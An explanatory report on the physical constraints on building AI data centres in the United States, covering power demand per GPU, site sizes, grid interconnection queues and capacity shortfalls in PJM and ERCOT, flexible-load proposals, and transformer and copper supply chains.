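# Physical limits on building AI data centres in the United States: power, gas turbines and construction labour

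## How much power and equipment an AI data centre needs

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that train and run AI models. Graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips do most of the computing. They perform many calculations at once and turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, on a cluster that drew 22 megawatts, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. The largest American site now operating has more than forty times that capacity for its computers alone.

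At that size, a data centre is a heavy construction project that needs as much electricity as a power station produces, and having the money for chips no longer determines how soon it opens. The builder also has to secure the electricity, the machines that generate and deliver it, the cooling plant and the workers to install the equipment. How much of each the site needs depends mainly on its peak power demand.

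### Power, energy and IT load

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) a million and a gigawatt (GW) a billion. By the reckoning in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a site of 1 GW draws enough for around a million American homes. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI computing, largely from satellite images and permits.)

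Energy is power multiplied by time. A site that draws 1 GW uses 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) in an hour and would use about 8.8 million MWh in a year at that rate. In practice it would use less. EPRI notes that a data centre with a peak capacity of 100 MW is unlikely to draw that much day and night. Fuel and electricity bills depend on the energy used, but the grid connection, transformers and turbines must be sized for the site's highest load, even if it lasts only an hour a year, so equipment shortages are measured in megawatts.

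A "one-gigawatt data centre" can mean a gigawatt of IT load, facility power or generating capacity, which causes much confusion in published figures. IT load is the power that the computing equipment alone draws. Facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT load at the worst hour is the peak power-usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. A site with a peak PUE of 1.4 needs 140 MW for every 100 MW of computers. Generating capacity has to be larger than facility power because power plants break down and need servicing.

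### From one chip to a power plant

An AI data centre needs roughly two and a half times the power its GPUs draw, because GPUs account for only about 40% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Multiplying the number of GPUs by the power rating of one GPU therefore gives far too low an estimate for the whole site.

Power per GPU is better estimated from a whole rack. NVIDIA, which designs the chips in most of the examples here, sells its GB300 generation in a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Lenovo, which builds a version of this rack, lists its heat load as 136 kW (118 kW removed by liquid cooling and 18 kW by air), or 1.9 kW per GPU. Figures for other NVIDIA systems are similar. For the preceding GB200 generation, NVIDIA tells designers to allow 1.2 MW for a block of eight racks, or 2.1 kW per GPU. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a smaller rack that draws about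 56 kW with 32 GPUs, or 1.75 kW per GPU.

Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) began building the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a dated record of its construction, cites SpaceX's stock-market filing for a cluster of 110,000 GB300 processors with 220 MW of "compute power", or 2.0 kW each. NVIDIA sometimes uses "GB300" for a set of two GPUs and one ordinary processor, but at 2.0 kW each, the processors in the filing must be single GPUs.

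A data centre's power plant must be able to supply more than the GPU racks draw, for three reasons. First, switches, storage and other computers outside the GPU racks also need power. At each of three stages of Colossus 2, Epoch AI's estimate of the IT load is about 1.14 times the power of the GPU servers. Second, the plant must cover cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 at the big cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 elsewhere, unless there is better evidence for a particular site. Third, the site needs spare generation to keep running while part of the plant is down for maintenance.

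| Running total per GB300 GPU | Hot site with its own power plant | Efficient site on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| GPU rack | 1.9 kW | 1.9 kW |
| With other IT equipment (× 1.14) | 2.2 kW | 2.2 kW |
| With peak cooling and losses (× 1.4 or × 1.2) | 3.0 kW | 2.6 kW |
| With spare generation (× 1.2 to 1.25, or none on site) | 3.6–3.8 kW | 2.6 kW |
| Total for 330,000 GPUs | about 1.2 GW | about 0.85 GW |

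Musk estimated on the podcast Cheeky Pint in February 2026 that running 330,000 GB300s takes roughly a gigawatt "at the generation level", or about 3 kW per GPU. The left-hand column of the table uses his allowances of 40% for cooling and a further 20–25% for taking generators out of service. Applying both allowances gives a total about a fifth higher than his. He also put 110,000 GPUs at roughly 300 MW, which is only 2.7 kW each and 1.36 times the compute power in the SpaceX filing. Musk did not show his intermediate steps, and he may have been rounding or expecting the racks to draw less than their full rating. OpenAI's plan for Abilene, Texas, provides a rough check from outside his companies. EPRI lists it at 1.2 GW for 400,000 GPUs of the same Blackwell family, which is also 3 kW each. So 3 kW per GPU is a fair planning figure for this generation of chips, though the actual figure may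 be perhaps a fifth higher or lower depending on the site.

Both of Musk's percentages depend on the site. The 40% is for Memphis, where summers are hot and the cooling has to handle the worst hour of the year. A cooler climate or a better cooling design would reduce it. The 20–25% applies because xAI built its own power plant. An owner with no other source of power has to buy spare generators, and one spare for every four or five running equals that proportion. A data centre on the grid uses reserves shared across the whole system. Those reserves still have to exist, but the data centre does not have to order them, which is a considerable advantage when turbines are scarce.

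During training, thousands of GPUs perform the same step at the same time, so a whole site's load can rise and fall suddenly, and builders have had to size electrical equipment for the peaks. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes rack power supplies with capacitors that charge when the load falls and discharge when it rises. In the company's test, these power supplies cut peak grid demand by 30% during language model training, which lets builders size closer to the average draw. The capacitors store only 65 joules per GPU, enough for about a thirtieth of a second at full load, so they smooth surges within a training run but cannot help on a hot afternoon or while a turbine is under repair.

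The other change is the next generation of racks, Vera Rubin, which NVIDIA lists as in full production. According to Hashrate Index, an industry publication, one rack of 72 GPUs draws 190 to 230 kW, or 2.6 to 3.2 kW per GPU. The upper figure covers only the rack, yet it matches what Musk allowed per GB300 with cooling and spare generation included. Lower cooling needs offset some of the increase, because the new racks accept water at 45°C, which most climates allow without chillers (the refrigeration machines that cool the water). Even with the lower cooling allowance of 1.2, the site would need roughly 3.6 to 4.4 kW per GPU before any spare generation. Each chip also does far more work than its predecessor, so the rise in power per chip doesn't mean the chips are less efficient. But anyone who orders generating equipment several years ahead has to size it for chips whose power needs are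 still uncertain.

### How large the sites have become

Epoch AI estimates that, as of November 2026, the largest AI data centre it tracks is the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of IT load. Colossus 2 follows with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene with 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The order of the top sites is uncertain because Epoch AI infers many of these values from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. It reports that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for New Carlisle gives a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 MW. The figures describe capacity, and a site may draw much less on a given day.

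The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3 times a year, Epoch AI reported in September 2026. The record for computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months, because better chips have slowed the growth in power. The difference between the two rates implies about 40% more computing per watt each year, which agrees with Epoch AI's separate estimate of how quickly AI hardware is becoming more efficient.

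The sites under construction are not quite on that pace. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of IT load in the second quarter of 2028. Doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's present size would give about 3,600 MW by then. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the ranking leaves out projects that have not broken ground, and a fast builder could still start and finish one by then. Colossus 2, for example, went from land clearing to an estimated 946 MW in under sixteen months.

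Developers have announced far more data centre capacity than they have built. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses of over 100 MW announced publicly since early 2021. North America accounts for 80% of the power in the 2025 proposals. The largest proposals are for campuses of several gigawatts whose developers intend to build and run their own off-grid power supply.

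Data centres of all kinds used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, twice their 2018 level, according to EPRI. The United States uses about 500 GW on average, so 4.4% is a little over 20 GW of continuous use. Estimates of the AI share vary widely. EPRI put American AI capacity at 5 GW in August 2025, while Epoch AI put the world total at about 30 GW for the last quarter of that year. Epoch AI also supplied the charts for EPRI's estimate, and most of the large sites it tracks are in the United States, so the 5 GW figure was probably too low.

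### What a builder needs, and in what order

A data centre needs five main inputs, and the builder usually puts them in place in this order:

1. land, with permission to build on it;
2. a source of power, either a grid connection or generators on site;
3. the shell, meaning foundations, walls and roof;
4. the electrical and cooling systems that fill the shell and surround it;
5. the chips, in their racks.

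The chips are installed last because they cost the most and lose value from the day they arrive. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2, a 946 MW site, at $35.8 billion. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel told Musk on Cheeky Pint that energy makes up only 10–15% of the cost of owning and running a data centre. An owner will therefore pay much more for electricity that comes sooner, since the alternative is leaving tens of billions of dollars of hardware idle.

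In practice the stages overlap. At Colossus 2, workers began clearing land next to an existing building in late February 2025. By early September they had installed a battery facility and 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW. Several gas turbines were in place across the state line in Mississippi but not yet fully connected. Six weeks later the turbines appeared to be connected, and Epoch AI dates the first cluster, of about 110,000 GPUs, to then. A second cluster of similar size followed by April 2026, and by June the site had roughly doubled again, while the roof of a third building was still half finished. Each block of chips could start once its share of the cooling and generation was ready. At the same ratio of chillers to load, a gigawatt of computers would need about 600 chillers, although xAI has since turned partly to large arrays of fans.

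Four terms describe how such a schedule slips. Lead time is the time from a firm order to delivery. A manufacturer's backlog is the equipment under firm order that it has not yet delivered. With a slot reservation, a buyer pays to hold a future place in the factory's schedule without placing a firm order. The critical path is the longest chain of dependent tasks in a project, which determines when the project finishes.

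Suppose a developer wants to run a small site from a single gas turbine, and orders the turbine and the electrical and cooling equipment on the first day. Clearing the land takes three months and building the shell takes another nine. The electrical and cooling equipment has a lead time of twelve months, so it arrives when the shell is ready. Installing it takes three months, and the building is finished in month 15. The turbine factory makes twelve machines a year and has a backlog of 24, so the lead time is about two years. The turbine arrives in month 24 and takes four months to install. Installing and testing the chips, which requires power, takes another two months, so the site opens in month 30.

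The turbine is on the critical path here, so putting up the building's shell in half the time would not make the site open any sooner. If the developer had paid for a turbine slot a year before breaking ground and later turned it into a firm order, the turbine would arrive in month 12 and be ready in month 16, and the site would open in month 18. The building would be finished in month 15, so having the turbine ready more than a month earlier would bring no further gain unless construction also sped up.

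Reservations also lengthen the queue for other buyers. If others had reserved twelve slots ahead of the developer's original order, the wait would have been three years, even though the backlog of firm orders would still have been 24. Musk says that waits also differ between parts of a single turbine, with the blades and vanes, the aerofoils in the path of the hot gas, arriving 12 to 18 months after the other parts.

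## Why a grid connection takes years

A data centre on the grid needs neither its own turbines nor spare generators, but its owner has to wait while other companies build the lines, substations and power plants it needs. Interconnection is the process of joining a large customer or a power plant to the grid, from the first study through the contract to the finished construction. A local utility usually owns the wires. In much of the country, a regional grid operator balances supply and demand across many utilities. PJM Interconnection does this in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in the District of Columbia. Its territory includes Northern Virginia and has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the Texas grid.

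### Connecting a data centre

The developer first files a request with the utility, stating how many megawatts it wants, where, and on what schedule it will reach full load. Requests cost little, so a developer may file them for several sites and build at only one. Texas has tried to discourage this with a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6. According to POWER magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026), the law requires anyone who wants 75 MW or more to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, show control of the site and commit money before ERCOT will study the project.

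Engineers then add the new load to a computer model of the grid. They simulate the hours of highest demand with a major line or power plant out of service, and check where wires would overload or the voltage would sag. They also check how the site would react to a fault, because thousands of servers disconnecting at once can unbalance the grid. In November 2026 PJM proposed rules to keep large computing loads connected through brief disturbances. The proposal was a response to an incident on 22 July, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

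The study lists the required works and estimates their cost. Some serve only the data centre, such as its substation and the line that feeds it. Others, called network upgrades, strengthen the shared grid and may be many miles away. The contract sets who pays. Under a standard contract that Texas regulators' staff drafted in November 2026, the customer would pay the full cost of its own connection and make nonrefundable contributions towards transmission works, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The customer's minimum bill would depend on its contracted peak demand, so asking for far more power than the site needs would become expensive.

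The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the Great Plains, proposes instead to limit what other customers contribute to upgrades. *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the limit as the lower of $500,000 per megawatt and $25 million per delivery point. Any request above 50 MW reaches the $25 million limit, so a gigawatt site needing $200 million of upgrades would have to pay $175 million itself.

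Deposits are small compared with the cost of an AI data centre. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most large customers had to post $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July 2026 to enter ERCOT's first group study. That is $50 million for a gigawatt, while Colossus 2, which is slightly smaller, cost about $36 billion. The deposit may deter a speculator with no financial backing, but it's a minor expense for a company that can afford the chips.

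Once the contract is in place, the utility secures land rights, orders transformers and circuit breakers, and builds the connection. This equipment can take years to arrive. In the last step, energisation, the utility and the grid operator test the meters and protective equipment and approve the connection. A finished data centre cannot draw power from the grid until it has this approval, and it then raises its load in stages.

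### Connecting a power plant

A power plant goes through much the same steps, except that engineers study whether the grid can carry its output. PJM used to study plants one after another. If one withdrew, those behind it could have to pay for a shared upgrade, and engineers had to repeat their studies. PJM now studies plants in groups and gives priority to those that are ready to build.

The old process explains much of the present shortage of new plants. According to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), a plant due to open by June 2027 would probably have joined the queue between 2015 and 2021. PJM expects new applicants to wait one to two years for their studies, but the development schedule for its benchmark gas plant has lengthened from 24 months to 44. A developer who waited for a connection agreement before starting development would need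 roughly five years in all.

PJM estimates that a gigawatt of data centre load can come online within 12 to 18 months. If a data centre and a power plant started construction on the same day, the data centre would be ready more than two years earlier.

Study results in the customer queue and the power plant queue also depend on each other. Engineers studying a data centre have to assume which plants will be running when it opens, and engineers studying a plant have to assume where demand will be. A plant near a data centre may remove the need for a long transmission line, but if the plant's developer cancels, the data centre may need the line.

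PJM has proposed to study both kinds of request together in a single 12-month process. The process would replace three full rounds of system studies with two rounds of screening and one full study. PJM cannot start until its current group of applications is further along, and it expects to open the first application window in late November 2027. The first results would arrive around the end of 2028, and construction would follow.

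### Accredited capacity

Even with every wire in place, the region needs enough power plants to serve the new load when supply is tightest. Plants may produce much less than their nameplate capacity at those times. A solar farm rated at 100 MW produces nothing before sunrise on a winter morning, and a gas plant may break down or run out of fuel in the cold. Grid planners therefore count on only part of a plant's nameplate capacity, called its accredited capacity.

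PJM estimates how much each type of plant contributes to reliability using a method called effective load carrying capability (ELCC). Planners simulate demand, weather and breakdowns, then compare how much the risk of shortage falls when they add a little more of that type with how much it falls when they add a perfectly reliable plant. The result depends on what is already on the grid.

Four-hour batteries get less credit as more join the grid because the remaining shortfall lasts longer. Suppose a region has 100 MW of plants that never fail. On its worst day, demand is 110 MW for four hours and 105 MW for the two hours before and the two hours after. At other times, demand is low enough to charge any battery. The first 5 MW of four-hour batteries can run throughout the four highest hours and cut the peak to 105 MW, so they get full credit. The region is then short by 5 MW for eight hours,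 or 40 MWh. Another 5 MW of four-hour batteries hold only 20 MWh, so they can supply only 2.5 MW across those eight hours and get 50% credit.

Solar, by contrast, loses credit because panels reduce the need for other plants while the sun is up, until the hours with the highest risk of a shortage fall after sunset or before dawn. Adding more panels does little for those hours. The industry association Advanced Energy United argues in *What ELCC is Telling Us About PJM's Capacity Crunch* that solar and batteries can raise each other's credit. If solar covered the first two of the eight hours of shortage in the example, the second group of batteries could spread its energy over the other six and earn 67% credit.

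So far, PJM's ratings fit the argument better for solar than for four-hour batteries, whose rating has fallen only two percentage points. PJM credited tracking solar, whose panels turn to follow the sun, with 14% of its nameplate capacity in *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2025/2026 Base Residual Auction*, 10% in *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* and 7% in *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*.

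| Type of plant | 2025/26 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 | Nameplate MW for 1,000 MW accredited, 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking solar | 14% | 10% | 7% | 14,300 |
| Four-hour battery | 59% | 59% | 57% | 1,750 |
| Ten-hour battery | 78% | 78% | 76% | 1,320 |
| Gas, combined cycle | 79% | 78% | 75% | 1,330 |
| Gas, turbine alone | 62% | 67% | 59% | 1,690 |
| Nuclear | 95% | 96% | 96% | 1,040 |

The fall for solar also reflects a change in demand. PJM expects its winter peak to grow faster than its summer peak, and its winter peaks come around dawn. Batteries are also less useful in long cold spells, because they can run down on the first day and fail to recharge overnight if every other plant is already at full output. PJM calculates that in such conditions, a perfectly reliable plant would provide more than 80% of its benefit in 2027 by supplying power during shortages. By 2035 that share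 would fall to 41%, because much of the benefit would come from recharging batteries between shortages.

Because of such projections, the Virginia utility Dominion Energy expects lower ratings for solar and storage and steadier ones for fossil plants, as its *Are ELCCs of renewable plus storage competitive with fossil fuel generation?* explains. The latest ratings only partly support that. The rating of a gas turbine without a steam turbine fell eight points in one year, four times as much as that of a four-hour battery. The same kind of turbine with a second fuel is rated at 76%, which suggests that PJM's planners are more concerned about the winter gas supply than about the reliability of the turbine.

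### How short PJM is

Headroom is the amount of accredited supply left after a region has covered its highest expected demand and the reserve it keeps for breakdowns and extreme weather:

Headroom = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserve

PJM forecast a peak of 164,579 MW for the year from June 2027 (Langbein 2025, *27/28 BRA Results*). With a 20% reserve, it would need about 197,500 MW of installed capacity. Each installed megawatt there counts, on average, as 0.772 MW of accredited capacity, so covering the peak and reserve requires about 152,400 MW of accredited capacity. Subtracting the raw peak from accredited supply would mix two different measures and hide the shortage.

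PJM buys most of its capacity in an auction, where owners commit plants to be available in a future year. The 2027/28 auction cleared 134,478 MW, and utilities that arrange their own supply committed another 11,299 MW. The total of 145,777 MW left a shortfall of 6,623 MW, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). PJM later reduced the shortfall to 6,517 MW by counting customers who agree to cut demand when prices rise.

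A newer auction, for 2028/29, did not close the gap. The figures below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) and *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026), along with the earlier results.

| | 2027/28 | 2028/29 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak demand | 164,579 MW | 165,954 MW |
| Peak plus reserve, accredited | 152,400 MW | 156,013 MW |
| Cleared in the auction | 134,478 MW | 138,318 MW |
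| Committed outside the auction | 11,299 MW | 10,864 MW |
| Headroom | −6,517 MW | −6,831 MW |
| Reserve margin in the auction (target 20%) | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Reserve margin for the whole region | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| Price per accredited MW-day | $333.44 | $325.00 |

The second auction cleared about 3,700 MW more than the first, but new plants and improvements to existing ones supplied only 525 MW of accredited capacity. Most of the rest came from higher accreditation ratings and from owners who offered plants they had previously held back. The higher ratings also raised the accredited requirement, so it grew much faster than forecast demand.

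Both auctions cleared at a price cap that PJM had agreed with state governors and federal regulators. PJM argues that the cap discourages investment and encourages owners to sell elsewhere. Even without the cap, the plants on offer would not have filled the gap, because unsold offers above it totalled only about 810 MW in the first auction and about 1,280 MW in the second. A higher price might have attracted plants whose owners made no offer, but few companies could have built a new plant in the two years before the delivery date.

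A negative result means that PJM would miss its target of a shortage on no more than one day in ten years, not that it will run out of power. PJM (2026) describes the consequence as slimmer reserves and greater risk. On these figures, PJM has no spare capacity for another gigawatt data centre that must run at full power through the worst hour. The auction for 2029/30 is due in December 2026.

### Why approved plants go unbuilt

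A signed connection agreement allows a developer to build a plant but doesn't require the developer to finish it. Since 2020, developers in PJM have terminated agreements for about 24 GW of projects, including 13.5 GW of gas. At PJM's 2028/29 ratings, that gas capacity would have counted as roughly 9 to 10.5 GW of accredited capacity, more than the shortfall in either auction.

PJM blames the delays on local permits, equipment and finance. Permitting accounts for 29% of the causes it has recorded for missed construction milestones since 2023. PJM also cites research by Columbia University's Sabin Center, which found that developers cancel at least 30% of large wind and solar projects during siting, largely because of local rules and opposition. Gas turbines and the transformers that connect plants to the grid used to take about 18 months to procure and now take three to four years. PJM puts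 the cost of a large plant at $2.5 billion, and when the schedule slips, developers pay interest for longer before the plant earns anything.

These causes are plausible, but PJM does not say how much of the 24 GW each accounts for. The milestone records cover delays, and some of the delayed plants may still open. PJM also has a reason to emphasise obstacles outside its control, since critics have blamed its queue. The queue and outside obstacles can both hold back the same plant, because a developer that spent years in the queue could end up with an agreement based on equipment prices and interest rates that no longer applied.

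About 57 GW of projects have completed PJM's studies and have either a signed agreement or an offer of one. These projects could add a lot of supply if their developers can overcome the same obstacles. But solar makes up much of PJM's recent applications, and it would earn little accredited capacity.

### Batch Zero and the Texas pause

In Texas, an overloaded queue of customers waiting for grid connections can stop even well-prepared projects. By July 2026, developers had asked ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, for 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record peak demand of 91 GW. Data centres accounted for about 90% of the requested power. To sort the requests, ERCOT created Batch Zero, a single study of many large customers that would determine how much power each could receive.

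On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres in the queue. In response, ERCOT paused Batch Zero and stopped letting data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more start drawing power. It had planned to check projects' land and permits while it studied the grid, but the order required the check to come first. As a result, ERCOT missed its 7 August deadline for classifying projects. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* says ERCOT will remove a project if its developer made materially false statements or doesn't answer in time.

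The pause does not apply to data centres under construction that ERCOT had already approved, to sites outside the ERCOT grid, or to sites that generate all their own power, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). The last exception gives developers another reason to build generation on site.

KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reported that in September ERCOT provisionally accepted 362 projects with about 192 GW of demand and excluded 373 others with more than 300 GW. According to the National Law Review, which gives a slightly higher total for the accepted projects, only 66.4 GW of that demand is in the top tier. That is still nearly three-quarters of ERCOT's record peak demand. The chairman of Texas's Public Utility Commission has said that much of the load will never arrive.

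A separate pause on state environmental permits for data centres began on 21 September and ended by 16 November. As of 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had also ended, although some reports described Texas as having lifted its whole freeze. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that ERCOT planned to finish its audit by 10 December and discuss it with the commission on 17 December. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centres, so they may still face restrictions after the audit ends.

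### Could flexible data centres connect sooner?

The headroom formula assumes that a data centre runs at full power in the region's worst hour. A data centre that reliably cut its load in that hour could use power plants that stand partly idle for most of the year. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new load this would allow in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025).

The study used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid areas that serve about 95% of the national peak. It added a constant new load to each area and cut that load back whenever total demand would have exceeded the area's past seasonal peak. It then increased the new load until the cuts reached a fixed share of the energy the load would have used in a year without cuts.

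| Share of yearly energy given up | New load across the country | Average hours a year with some curtailment | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Cutting 0.25% of a year's energy use is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours, but the cuts are spread over 85 hours because most are partial.

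Accepting occasional interruptions in exchange for an earlier connection looks attractive to an owner with expensive chips. If the $36 billion cost of Colossus 2 were spread over five years, losing 1% of a year's use would cost about $70 million, while waiting a year with the chips installed would cost about $7 billion. Interrupting a training run may cost more than the lost hours alone, but the difference is large enough to cover much of that extra cost.

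It is less certain that the power would be available. The Duke estimate assumes that existing plants can safely meet past peak demand, and it leaves out transmission limits, so a local line could overload even when the region has power to spare. Norris and colleagues found room for about 18 GW in PJM if data centres cut their energy use by 0.5%, yet PJM is already short of accredited supply. Both can be true because PJM's auction covers a forecast peak that includes future data centres, plus a reserve. A new site that always switched off in time would leave the shortage unchanged. But because reserves are thin, PJM might need the site to cut its load more often than past demand implies.

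The average length of a cut is also a poor guide to a cold spell that lasts for days. A data centre could run backup generators through it, within the limits of its fuel supply and air permit, or shut down for much longer than two hours. PJM accepts that AI computing may be more flexible than older data centre work, but wants data centre companies to show how much they can cut their power use.

### New federal rules and flexible service

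Grid operators have started to design services around this bargain, partly under pressure from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered six regional operators to justify their rules for large customers or propose better ones. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration had wanted. The six did not include ERCOT, whose connection rules Texas regulators oversee.

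All six operators have now filed proposals, which differ considerably:

- PJM would let customers connect sooner if they can cut their load within five minutes of an instruction. A first failure would suspend the service for 120 days and a second would end it.
- SPP already has a service that lets a large customer connect for up to seven years before it has firm supply. It proposes another for places that need no new network upgrades, with a cut to zero whenever the local price exceeds $25 per MWh.
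- New York's operator would offer firm and interruptible service, as well as a service for sites that take no power from the grid.
- New England's operator would require customers who want firm service to bring new power supply with them.

PJM's planners can rely on its service because it tolerates little failure, while SPP's price trigger could cause frequent interruptions. Both services are new, and it is not yet known how data centres will respond to them.

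An earlier PJM plan went further and would have curtailed large customers who had not secured matching new generation. FERC rejected most of it on 9 October. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that the commission found the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. PJM could still create a register of large loads, but the states decide which customers lose power first in an emergency, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. PJM wants its new services to take effect on 16 March 2027, if FERC approves them.

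FERC has also held up PJM's attempt to buy 6.8 GW of new capacity outside its normal auctions. PJM intended to begin on 30 September, but FERC objected to several terms, including how PJM would divide the cost among customers. *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (Howland, 2026) reported that PJM planned to submit a revised version by 29 October. The Department of Energy wants data centres, rather than existing customers, to pay the cost of serving data centres. Even if PJM had signed contracts at the end of 2026, a gas plant begun then on a 44-month schedule would not open until the second half of 2030, more than a year after the 2028/29 shortage it was meant to relieve.

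## Transformers and switchgear

A data centre needs transformers whether it buys electricity from the grid or generates its own. A transformer changes the voltage of alternating current using two coils of wire around a steel core. Current in the first coil magnetises the core, and the changing magnetic field produces a voltage in the second coil. If the second coil has a tenth as many turns, it delivers a tenth of the voltage and about ten times the current.

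Power lines run at high voltage because delivering the same power then takes less current, which allows thinner wires and wastes less energy as heat. A gigawatt at 345,000 volts takes about 1,700 amperes in each of a line's three conductors. At 415 volts, a common level in data halls, it would take about 1.4 million amperes. Builders therefore lower the voltage in stages and make the last big step close to the computers.

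### From the transmission line to the rack

Electricity from the grid usually passes through these devices in turn:

1. A high-voltage circuit breaker cuts the site off within a fraction of a second if there is a fault.
2. The main power transformer lowers the transmission voltage to a medium voltage, such as 34,500 volts.
3. Medium-voltage switchgear, a row of metal cabinets containing breakers and sensors, divides the power among the buildings and isolates any circuit that fails.
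4. A unit substation, which combines a smaller transformer with its own switchgear, lowers the voltage again beside the data hall. A pad-mounted transformer, a steel box on a concrete base, can do the same job.
5. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) carries the load on batteries if the supply fails, while an automatic transfer switch moves it to backup generators.
6. Power distribution units split the supply among the racks.

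Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and for a data centre one MVA is roughly one megawatt. A site that draws a gigawatt could use five main transformers of 200 MVA each, plus a sixth in case one fails. It would need 400 smaller transformers beside the data halls if each were rated at 2.5 MVA, not counting spares.

A site with its own power plant needs more transformer capacity than a grid-connected one. Large generators produce electricity at roughly 10,000 to 25,000 volts, so a generator step-up transformer (GSU) raises the voltage to carry the power across the campus, and other transformers then lower it in two steps. A grid-connected gigawatt site needs about 2,000 MVA of its own transformers for the two steps down. If the site had its own 1,250 MW of generators, including spares, step-up transformers would add 1,250 MVA. Small generators close to the computers can reduce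 the transformer capacity needed by feeding the medium-voltage switchgear directly.

### How a large transformer is made

A transformer's core is made of thousands of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel. Steelmakers roll and heat this steel so that its crystals line up, which lets it magnetise easily in one direction and reduces the energy lost in the core. Workers cut the sheets to shape and stack them.

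Winders then wrap paper-insulated copper conductor around large cylinders. They guide much of it by hand, because a gap or a damaged layer of paper can cause a short circuit years later. Paper also absorbs moisture, which weakens the insulation, so workers dry the assembled core and coils in a heated vacuum chamber for days. They then seal the assembly in a steel tank, which they fill with oil under vacuum to keep out air bubbles. The oil insulates the coils and carries away heat.

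Finally, engineers test the transformer at voltages far above normal, including simulated lightning strikes. If it fails, workers may have to drain the tank, repair the coils and dry everything again.

Factories do not quickly make more transformers when orders rise. If drying a transformer takes a week and a factory has one chamber that holds one unit, the factory can finish at most 52 a year, however many coil winders it hires. A second chamber helps only if the factory also has enough cranes, floor space and test equipment.

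Manufacturers also blame a shortage of specialist workers for their failure to keep up with demand, according to *Transformer troubles*, an analysis by Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske for the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Virginia Transformer plans a training centre inside its new Alabama factory, which will eventually employ 1,100 people, according to *Virginia Transformer to build new Alabama transformer plant, hire 1,100* in Plant Services.

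Utilities often specify their own voltages, cooling systems and even small components. These custom designs take more engineering time, and they mean a manufacturer can rarely build large units for stock or move an unfinished one to another customer.

### Electrical steel and copper

The United States has only one producer of grain-oriented steel, AK Steel, now part of Cleveland-Cliffs. Many transformer makers import the steel or partly finished cores. Wood Mackenzie also names copper windings as a possible bottleneck, because few suppliers make wire to the required specifications.

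Copper itself may become scarce. S&P Global's *Gas turbine, copper supply seen as near-term data center constraints in PJM* (2026) reports that Charles River Associates, PJM's forecasting consultant, ranks copper as the greatest potential supply risk for data centres because supply depends on how much existing mines produce and how quickly new supply can be developed. The firm expects the main risk to fall between 2027 and 2030, when data centre construction worldwide should peak.

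Yao and Dvorkin (2026), two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, tried to estimate the resulting equipment shortage in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*. They forecast how much equipment the United States would need, including replacements for old units, converted it into tonnes of material, and compared this with the material that makers of grid equipment could expect to receive. They project that, under high growth, copper will run short from 2027 and the country will lack 14.5% of the ordinary transformers it needs by 2030.

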